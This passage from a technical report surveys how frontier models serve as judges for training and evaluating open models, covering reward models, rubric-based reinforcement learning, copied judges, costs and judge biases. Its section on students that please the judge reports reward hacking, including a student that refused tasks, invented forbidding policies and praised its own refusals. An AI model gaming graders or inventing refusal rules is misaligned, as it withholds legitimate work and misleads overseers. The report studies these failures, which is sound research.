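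A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on these scores agreed with people's choices on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four older datasets. People often disagree with one another about such answers too, so this result is better than it sounds. On 400 pairs where ties were allowed, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time.

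Cui and colleagues then used a version of the reward model, also trained on some human preference data, for reinforcement learning on a chat model. The reward model scored 40,960 new answers, in 80 rounds of 512, without GPT-4 grading them. The chat model's average win rate against OpenAI's older models rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, but its average on tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3 to 64.3. GPT-4 judged the wins and had also produced the scores used to train the reward model. On a smaller sample, human judges gave a similar average win rate, but their win rate on one of the three tests was 46%, compared with 61% from GPT-4.

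In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on the UltraFeedback scores, which others had produced, pairing the top answer to each prompt with one of the other three at random. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 chips.

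The team also tested whether training on the comparisons worked better than training on the top-rated answers alone. On MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of ten, the fine-tuned model scored 6.64. Further fine-tuning on only the top-rated answers lowered the score to 6.19, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 7.00. But on a second chat test, the gain from DPO was 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

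With longer training, Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr remained much worse than proprietary models at mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it.

### Preference data in current open recipes

The reasoning version of Olmo 3 uses preference pairs that no judge has labelled. For each of 200,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues paired an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and always treated the larger model's answer as the better one. The idea, called delta learning, is that a consistent difference in quality matters more than how good either answer is. They also avoided using a judge because judging works best with answers from many different models,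 and few open models show their reasoning.

DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, but its scores for following precise instructions fell slightly. The team added pairs labelled by a judge for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

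Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that the shortcut can fail. They trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a preference dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When they replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, the score fell by an average of 0.14 points across several such pairs.

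They attribute the failure to habits that distinguish the two models. If the larger model has some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, then looking only at that feature identifies the "better" answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Bullet points alone then predict the label 70% of the time, and the student can lower its loss by adding bullets instead of reasoning better. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't help, because every batch has the same bias.

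The gap of almost five points is only partly due to the judge, because the original dataset also drew on more models. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the student models tested. The experiment also doesn't measure how much a frontier judge adds, which would require comparing it with an open-weight judge on the same answers.

Human preferences are another alternative to labels from frontier models. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on human preferences that came with a sentence or two of explanation. It scored 87.8% on RM-Bench, a test of judges, compared with 87.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. On a second test, it scored 77.2% and Claude scored 81.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how the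 trained judge compares with the best ones available now.

### Copying the judge

A follower can also train a small model to grade like a frontier model. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this for a different purpose in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They wanted to make better use of scarce human experts, and used a Claude model in place of the expert.

In their main experiment, the student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, learned to write 1,000-word short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a detailed critique of each story, then scored it out of 100. Using Claude's scores directly as the reward raised the student's average by 39 points, which the researchers treated as the full gap to recover. The copy was a second Qwen3 of the same size, fine-tuned to reproduce Claude's critiques and scores. It graded the student during reinforcement learning, and at fixed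 intervals Claude graded a batch of the student's latest stories to update the copy.

| Stories Claude graded at the start | Later batches | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3 graded with Claude's instructions) | None | 8% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 every 500 steps | About 80% |
| 9,000 | 4,500 every 500 steps | About 80% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 every 800 steps | 100% |

The successful version that used the fewest of Claude's gradings needed up to 20 times fewer than direct training did. The paper's ratios imply roughly 7,500 gradings in total, made up of the first 3,000 and three later batches of 1,500. The student wrote 64 stories per step, and the copy graded 32,000 stories for every new batch that Claude graded.

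The two lighter versions fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton used the same training settings for all versions, and suspect that tuning them could have prevented this. The 100% mark depends on where the researchers chose to stop training directly on Claude's scores, since that training eventually made the stories too alike. They ran each method only once or twice.

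Claude's critiques mattered more than its scores in training a reward model to copy its judgments. A reward model trained on the scores alone, with as much data as the largest version, became unreliable within 200 steps after every update. It kept rating the student's stories highly while Claude's ratings of them fell. A reward model trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both.

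This makes judging harder to protect than problem-solving, because a customer who asks for a critique has to receive it. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The copy received only the expert's written report and score, not its hidden reasoning. With 3,000 initial gradings and batches of 1,500, it closed the whole gap. However, Haiku was a better grader to begin with, and closed 39% of the gap without any of the expert's gradings.

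### Judges written as programs

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, to write down how it would judge answers, and it produced 80 short Python programs based on ten rubrics. One program scores an answer's logical coherence by measuring how much its vocabulary changes from one part to the next, with penalties for contradictions and for text that breaks off. They used 500 labelled pairs of answers to discard weak programs and weight the rest, which then voted on each new pair. Across five datasets, the programs chose the right answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5.

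The team then trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, using either GPT-4's labels or the programs' votes.

| Dataset and source of labels | Cost of labels | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
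| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The programs cost 45 to 50 times less, and the saving grows with the dataset because they can be rerun without further requests. Their apparent advantage on RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, deserves little weight because all four reward models judged unfamiliar answers poorly, given that guessing would score about 50%. The comparison is also with GPT-4, which was an old and expensive judge by 2026. Programs that count words and track topics may be good enough to sort clear cases, and Huang and colleagues got better results by sending uncertain pairs to a language model.

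### When the student outgrows the copy

A copied judge can do well on a fixed test and still fail in training. Suppose the copy overrates stories that end with the narrator waking from a dream, and the student writes such endings 1% of the time. Only about 30 of 3,000 graded stories would help correct the mistake, and the mistake would hardly affect the copy's measured accuracy. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring stories more common, and once half the stories end with a dream, the mistake affects half the rewards.

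Ye and Benton saw the effect of such drift when they used copies from successive rounds to train new students from scratch, one student per copy. All the copies agreed with Claude about equally well on the student's early stories. After several hundred steps, the later copies agreed with Claude consistently better. The first copy, which had learned only from stories the student wrote before training, couldn't recover the full gap.

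Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ helps keep the student close to the kind of answers the reward model can score accurately. The penalty also limits how much the student can change. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes collecting new data during training as the most direct remedy for inaccurate scoring.

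A fixed reward doesn't always fail when the student's answers drift during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student wrote 25,600 answers during training, and the average reward never exceeded the share of answers that were correct. The questions had an answer key, so a good answer was easier to define than in story writing. A larger student or a longer run might also have found more to exploit.

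### What remains after access ends

If a frontier developer closes a rival's account, the rival can't get new verdicts from the model but keeps every label, reward model and program it already has. Developers who never had an account can also use published labels, such as UltraFeedback's.

A provider has some influence over a training run in progress because the follower needs fresh verdicts. If the provider cuts off access after the first batch, the copy will become less reliable as the student changes. Cutting access later has less effect. In Ye and Benton's experiment, the copies from the second and third rounds could train a new student from scratch and recover the whole gap without further grading from Claude. That student started from the same Qwen3 model and wrote the same kind of stories. A follower with a much stronger student or a new task would probably have to buy verdicts again.

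## A frontier model as the live grader in reinforcement learning

A follower can have the frontier model grade every attempt as the student makes it, instead of training a copy of the judge. The grades are then always based on the student's latest answers, but the follower has to keep paying for them until training ends.

### One training step

Suppose a prompt asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and the student writes four answers. The rubric has three criteria. A good answer explains that starch recrystallizes sooner in the cold (weight 5), says that drying out isn't the main cause (weight 3) and suggests freezing the bread instead (weight 2). The judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion. If $z_k$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the weight, the reward is

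$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Recent projects mostly turn these rewards into a training signal with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

| What the answer covers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0.2 | −1.41 |
| Starch | 0.5 | 0 |
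| Drying out and freezing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Starch and drying out | 0.8 | 1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.045}$, or about 0.21. Training makes every token of the best answer more likely and every token of the worst one less likely. The two average answers have no effect. Developers usually limit how much one step can change these probabilities. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the student got no further credit for raising a token's probability above 1.3 times its previous value or cutting it below 0.8 times that value.

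Only differences within the group affect the advantages, so a judge that adds 0.1 to every score does no harm. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same four advantages, even if the judge would rank the answers differently on a second run.

Coarse verdicts produce more ties, which leave the student less to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better student in 10 of 16 comparisons, though often by a small margin. They weren't consistently more accurate. With the open-weight gpt-oss-20b as judge, the ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than the true-or-false verdicts did, but the student trained on them did better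 in seven of eight comparisons.

### From written principles to rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Constitutional AI guided training with a fixed set of written principles for every task, and a language model did some of the labelling that people had done. Google researchers developed a similar approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). These methods typically stored the model's preferences and trained a separate reward model on them. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described online AI feedback, in which a language model compares pairs of answers that the model being trained has just written.

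*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the general principles with a separate rubric for each prompt. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them throughout the 300 training steps. The student did best when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. It then outscored a student whose judge had no rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so some of that gain may reflect its own preferences. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because that test has an answer key.

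The team also trained students on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge has no rubric | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares with an expert answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model writes the rubric unaided | 32.0% |
| RL, people write the rubric | 34.8% |
| RL, model writes the rubric from an expert answer | 35.9% |

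Training on a judge's grades produced a better student model than training on the expert answers, even when the judge had no rubric. A larger set of expert answers might have narrowed the gap, but a rival developer with only a few thousand prompts may gain more from having its student's answers graded than from buying good answers to copy.

The choice is different in mathematics, where a program can check answers. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared several rewards on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They used a student with only 125 million parameters and the open-weight Qwen3-8B as the judge. They asked the judge to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the student's reasoning was right, and based the reward on the probabilities of those two words, which gives a finer score than the word itself. A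 frontier service that returned only text would have to write out a number instead.

| Source of the reward | Training questions | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with a trusted answer key | 7,356 | 30.5% |
| Verifier with GPT-4's answers as the key | 385,500 | 36.0% |
| Judge | 385,500 | 33.1% |
| Judge and a model trained to spot correct solutions | 385,500 | 40.7% |

Training with the judge beat training with the trusted answer key, but it used about 50 times as many questions. On the same large set, the judge alone did worse than a verifier that used GPT-4's answers. Those answers also cost much less, because the frontier model solves each question only once.

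Judges did better on harder problems. Shen, Tu and Wang trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 student on the same 919 contest problems with either a judge's rewards or a verifier's. The student scored 1.3 to 1.8 points higher with the judge on the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each contest has only 30 problems, although the scores average 32 attempts at each problem. Combining the two rewards, with 14,110 extra problems for the judge, gave the best scores in all three years.

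### Stronger judges, similar students

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much difference a frontier judge makes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times on the same questions and rubrics, changing only the judge.

| Judge during training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Chinese legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
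| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Claude's leverage was −1.5, −1.9 and −1.5 points against the best open-weight judge on each test. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they show no sign of an advantage for Claude, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the tests. Claude gave higher rewards to longer answers, so its student hit the length limit more often.

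The team attributes this to its rubrics, which it says contain most of the knowledge needed for grading. A judge needs to know physics to decide whether an explanation is "scientifically accurate", but not to check whether it says that freezing water expands because of hydrogen bonding. Judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 more often on criteria that stated the expected content, although the team had only 59 examples of vaguer criteria. If the team is right, a frontier model is more useful for writing a rubric than for applying it.

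Other comparisons also found modest differences. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a student model graded by GPT-4o-mini scored 27.9% on medical questions, and one graded by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26.7%. Without rubrics, the scores were 25.3% and 22.0%, so the rubric made up for much of the smaller judge's weakness. When Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter judge with gpt-oss-20b, the effect on scores ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 3.4, depending on the student, the test and the form of the verdicts.

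However, a judge that makes many mistakes can cause a model to lose some of its gains as training continues. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with either GPT-4o-mini or the open-weight gpt-oss-120b as judge, and checked both judges against a panel of three frontier models. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1%. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% on HealthBench after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 31.6%.

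The weak judge in that comparison was a cheap proprietary model. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of medical criteria and 93.0% of scientific ones, less than a point ahead of gpt-oss-120b on both. The team didn't train a student with GPT-5, but such a small lead leaves little room for it to improve on gpt-oss-120b as a grader for tasks like these.

### Half a million verdicts

With 128 prompts per step, 8 answers to each and 500 steps, a student writes

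$$128 \times 8 \times 500 = 512{,}000$$

answers, and each one needs a verdict. *Autorubric* (2026) gives an idea of the price. Google's cheap Gemini 3 Flash graded 50 steps of 32 prompts with 8 answers each for about $12. That is 12,800 answers at just under a tenth of a cent each, with seven or eight criteria per answer. At that rate, 512,000 verdicts would cost $480.

A top model would cost more. If it cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and each verdict took 2,000 tokens of reading and 300 of writing, the run would cost $8,960. If the judge also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the total would rise to $21,760, which a large laboratory could still afford.

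Time may be a tighter limit than money, because a step normally can't finish until its 1,024 answers have been scored. If the provider accepts 1,000 requests a minute, grading takes about a minute per step, or eight and a half hours over the run. But some projects send a separate request for each criterion, to keep one judgement from influencing another. With 7.5 criteria per answer, each step needs 7,680 requests, and grading takes nearly eight minutes per step, or 64 hours over the run. Whole training steps took about six minutes in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Providers' cheaper batch services don't help if results can take up to a day, since 500 steps might then take more than a year.

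A follower can reduce the delay by putting all the criteria into one request, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and by sending each answer to the grader as soon as the student finishes it. Comparing answers in pairs lengthens the delay, because eight answers form 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores.

A live run also needs steady access to the same judge, because switching judges partway through would change what the student model is rewarded for. In *QUBRIC*'s audit of 100 verdicts, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly accepted 25 criteria and wrongly rejected none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 18. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, but Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a live run was "extremely unlikely" because DeepSeek's access was so widely distributed.

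Grading locally avoids these problems. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, using verdicts from GPT-4o. With this classifier as the judge, a student's score on science rubrics rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the student reached 0.594 and grading took 10.7 times as long.

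### What a score can teach

A score from one to ten carries at most $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits of information, and less if the judge mostly gives sevens and eights. All 512,000 scores would fit in about 210 kilobytes. A written solution carries far more. If the student's average loss on a teacher's 500-token solution is 0.5 bits per token, the solution contains 250 bits that the student didn't predict, about as much as 75 scores.

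But much of that information is about the teacher's wording, while a score is about what the student wrote. A teacher's solution to the bread question may never mention drying out, but if the student keeps giving that as the cause, a low score makes it less likely to do so again. The score doesn't show what to write instead, so the student has to produce a better answer itself at least occasionally.

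This is also why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts. Rewarding a teacher's answer would amount to fine-tuning on it, and a collection of good answers contains none of the student's mistakes for training to discourage.

A developer can try to correct for the mismatch by weighting each teacher answer by how likely the student is to write it relative to the teacher. But small differences multiply over a long answer. If the student gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% lower than the teacher did, the weight is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, so the answer has little effect on training. A customer also couldn't calculate the weight without the teacher's token probabilities.

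A follower that uses a live frontier judge therefore doesn't have to run its own judge, but it still has to generate the student's answers. Liu and colleagues used 32 chips to train the student and another 32 to run the judge, so paying a provider for the verdicts would have halved the number of chips they needed. The saving would be a smaller share of the total for a coding agent that works for an hour before the judge grades the result.

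### Students that learn to please the judge

Reinforcement learning encourages anything that raises the score, including answers that mislead the judge. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated, every 25 steps, the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

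Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In others, the judge credited a claim the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

Student models can exploit the rubric even when the judge applies it correctly. When the panel models used the rubrics, they preferred the medical student model trained with gpt-oss-120b to its untrained version on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. An answer could likewise add five false causes of staleness and still get full marks under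 the bread rubric.

A weak student can also find flaws in a much stronger judge. Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen judges on verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, then used those judges to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the judges scored answers immediately, the rewards they gave kept rising, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the student eventually fell. When the judges reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

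When the researchers read the answers, they found that the student's apparent success came from refusing to do the tasks, inventing policies that forbade them and praising its own refusals. GPT-4.1 still preferred these answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark, which placed the student above Gemini 2.5. Adding warnings about the trick to gpt-oss-120b's instructions didn't solve the problem. So checking the finished student with a second frontier model may not be enough, and a follower would need people to read some of the answers.

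Shen, Tu and Wang found that the accuracy of some of their student models fell sharply when they were trained only on a model's rewards, even though the rewards stayed high. Mixing in problems with an answer key prevented this.

Judges also can't preserve the quality of output they aren't shown. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a student model whose judge was given only its final answers. When the developers also rewarded the shortest reasoning, the average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved.

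Another remedy is to change the rubric as the student changes. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a student trained with changing rubrics scored 3.4 to 13.0 points higher on four benchmarks than one trained with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 was the judge. A follower that used a frontier model to update the rubric would need access to it throughout training, even if a local model did the grading.

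A follower can also stop training before the damage accumulates. The judge's rewards are a poor guide to when to stop, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments they kept rising almost to the end of every run. The team instead had the student write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. Measuring the gap takes only the student's probabilities, so the follower needs no further verdicts.

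## Proprietary judges in evaluation and model selection

Developers can settle many questions, such as how much of the training data should be creative writing, only by trying the options. They train a version of the model for each option, have every version answer the same prompts, keep the one whose answers score best and start the next round from there. A frontier model can score the answers without supplying any training data.

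Suppose a follower trains three versions of a model on data that is 5%, 10% and 20% creative writing. A frontier model compares each version's answers with those of the current release, and the new versions win 51%, 56% and 53% of the time. The follower keeps the second version, then tries three learning rates. The verdicts in each round determine only which of three options the follower keeps, which is at most 1.6 bits of information. But ten such rounds select one recipe from $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, and the follower has to train only 30 versions.

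### Noise and lucky winners

Some of the difference between those win rates is luck. With a true win rate $p$ and $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or 2.2 percentage points for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 500$. A version exactly as good as the current release will usually score somewhere between 45.6% and 54.4%, and one that deserves to win 52% of the time will come out ahead in only about four tests out of five. The 56% and 53% in the example both carry this error. If the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the follower may well have kept the wrong version. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

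Picking the best of many versions adds a second problem, because the follower can mistake luck for progress. If ten versions are all exactly as good as the current release, the luckiest will win about 53.4% of its comparisons on average, again assuming independent errors. Testing the winner again on new prompts corrects this, but it costs more, and developers are often trying to spend less. *QUEST* compared variants of its research agent on random subsets of two large benchmarks, of 1,266 and 2,158 questions, because full runs took too much time and money.

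### From MT-Bench to HealthBench

A judged benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with instructions for a model that grades the answers. The format became popular with MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The table draws mainly on *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which brought several of these benchmarks into one program.

| Benchmark | Material | What the judge decides | Prescribed judge |
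|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations | A score from 1 to 10 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions | Whether the answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 prompts | One of five verdicts against an older GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 prompts | One of five verdicts against o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1, or Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard |
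| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | 498 prompts in 23 languages | Which of two answers is better | GPT-4o |
| HealthBench | 5,000 medical conversations | Whether the answer meets each criterion | GPT-4.1 |

All the prescribed judges are proprietary. In Arena-Hard, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the other two, and it judges each pair twice. This probably helps reduce noise. Liu and colleagues reproduce a published score of 78.6% for GPT-4.1 on the 250 creative-writing prompts of version 2.0, with a margin of error of about two points either way. Simple win-or-lose verdicts on that many prompts would give a margin of about five points.

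OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It has 48,562 distinct criteria, so the judge makes many small decisions instead of one overall comparison. Judges are also replacing simpler programs. Arena, which runs public leaderboards, used to apply fixed rules to decide whether a failed command was an agent's own mistake. The rules misclassified some correct tests and empty searches, so Arena switched to a language model on October 12, 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

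Judges are much better at ranking models than at deciding individual comparisons. Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On recent pairs of answers from 20 strong models, the best judges' agreement with human voters was only 0.17. When the researchers relabelled 200 examples by hand, they did little better, at about 0.2. But random errors largely cancel over many prompts. With 100 prompts per model, their judge's ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 54 Elo points, equivalent to predicting a 58% win rate for an even match. An error of that size is tolerable for placing a new model on a leaderboard, but it is larger than most differences between two versions of the same model.

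### Judged scores in open model reports

Three open model reports from 2026 depend on judges to very different degrees. *OpenResearcher* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to score a web-search agent on four benchmarks. GPT-4.1 only checks whether the agent's short final answer matches the reference, so another competent judge would probably give nearly the same scores.

The judge matters more for the chat scores in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which reports results on four judged benchmarks. On the English version of MT-Bench, the project's 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.86, its 8-billion-parameter model 7.79 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b 7.85. If scores typically vary by two points between questions, the standard error on 80 questions is 0.22, which is larger than the gaps between these models, so MT-Bench can't separate them.

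*MeditronFO* (2026) describes a medical dataset and the models trained on it. Four of its five medical tests have answer keys. The fifth is HealthBench, which the team graded with the open-weight Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1. For one student model, EuroLLM-22B, the five-test average rose by 0.8 points, and HealthBench accounted for 0.7 of that, so a single judged test can determine whether a training recipe appears to work.

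Research on training methods relies on proprietary judges too, as in the Zephyr and *QUBRIC* experiments.

### Test questions from a frontier model

A follower that keeps selecting models on the same prompts will need new ones, and a frontier model can help find or write them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes BenchBuilder, which uses language models to pick challenging prompts from large collections of real chats without human help. This process produced Arena-Hard's first 500 prompts. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench's conversations came partly from models and partly from people trying to make models fail.

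Models make mistakes when they write questions. In the MeditronFO project, a clinician checked 60 model-written medical items, found factual errors in six and rejected ten. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash identified errors in only three of those six. A broader quality screen with the same model caught nine of the ten rejected items but also flagged 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. The items were training data, but test questions written the same way would presumably have similar faults.

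Answer keys written by people may be no more reliable than those written by models. The same team had gpt-oss-120b answer each multiple-choice question eight times. It never reached the official answer for 8.4% of the questions with human-written keys, compared with 7.7% and 8.2% in two sets with model-written keys. Some of these questions may have been too hard for it.

A bad test question usually does less harm than a bad training task. Suppose 10% of the questions have a wrong answer key and every version of the student model fails them equally often. A true gap of 5 points between two versions then shrinks to 4.5 points, but the better version still ranks first.

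### Length, order and family resemblance

Adding prompts reduces noise but not a judge's biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that the order of the answers strongly influenced GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, and that most judges favoured the first answer. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the answers on a difficult set of pairs. The smallest judge they tested, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, changed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7 was far more accurate but still changed 14.7%. Showing every pair in both orders cancels a steady preference for one position but doubles the number of judgments needed.

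Yang and colleagues also added harmless padding to answers. Their measure of bias towards length was 55% for the small Qwen3 and about 13% for the MiniMax judges. AlpacaEval now corrects for length with a statistical model. In simplified form, it fits the probability that an answer wins as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\theta + \phi\,\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, $\theta$ reflects the quality of the model, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $\phi$ is the judge's taste for length. The corrected win rate is the prediction at $\Delta = 0$. If two models are equally good but one writes so much more that $\phi\Delta = 0.4$, its raw win rate is 60% and its corrected rate is 50%. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the correction raised the benchmark's correlation with human rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns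 that the size of this bias depends on the judge's model family, so a correction fitted to one provider's model may not suit another's.

Evidence that judges prefer their own answers came later. The MT-Bench paper had too little data to determine whether they do. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) re-examined the MT-Bench judgements and found that GPT-4 seemed to favour its own answers, although it agreed with people over 80% of the time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) summarises earlier work and puts the usual size of this bias at 10 to 25%. Some benchmarks now guard against this bias. For example, *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) doesn't let a judge score models from its own provider.

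That rule wouldn't protect a follower whose student model learned from the judge's answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025), which named this problem, found that judges favoured students trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it was derived from or one derived from it, or from another model in the same family. The paper also found this bias harder to detect than those already known.

Preference leakage can mislead a follower about the value of frontier data. Suppose the follower trains one version of a student on Claude's answers and another on an open-weight model's, and people would find the two equally good. If Claude is the judge and picks the version trained on its own answers in 55% of comparisons because the style is familiar, the follower will conclude that Claude's data is better and buy more of it. The measured leverage of Claude's data is then five points too high, or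 more if the follower compares each version's win rate against a third model.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because their mistakes overlap. When *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge, its kappa with human annotators was 0.68, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.82 and 0.83. Repeated votes from the same judge overlap even more. For $K$ votes whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

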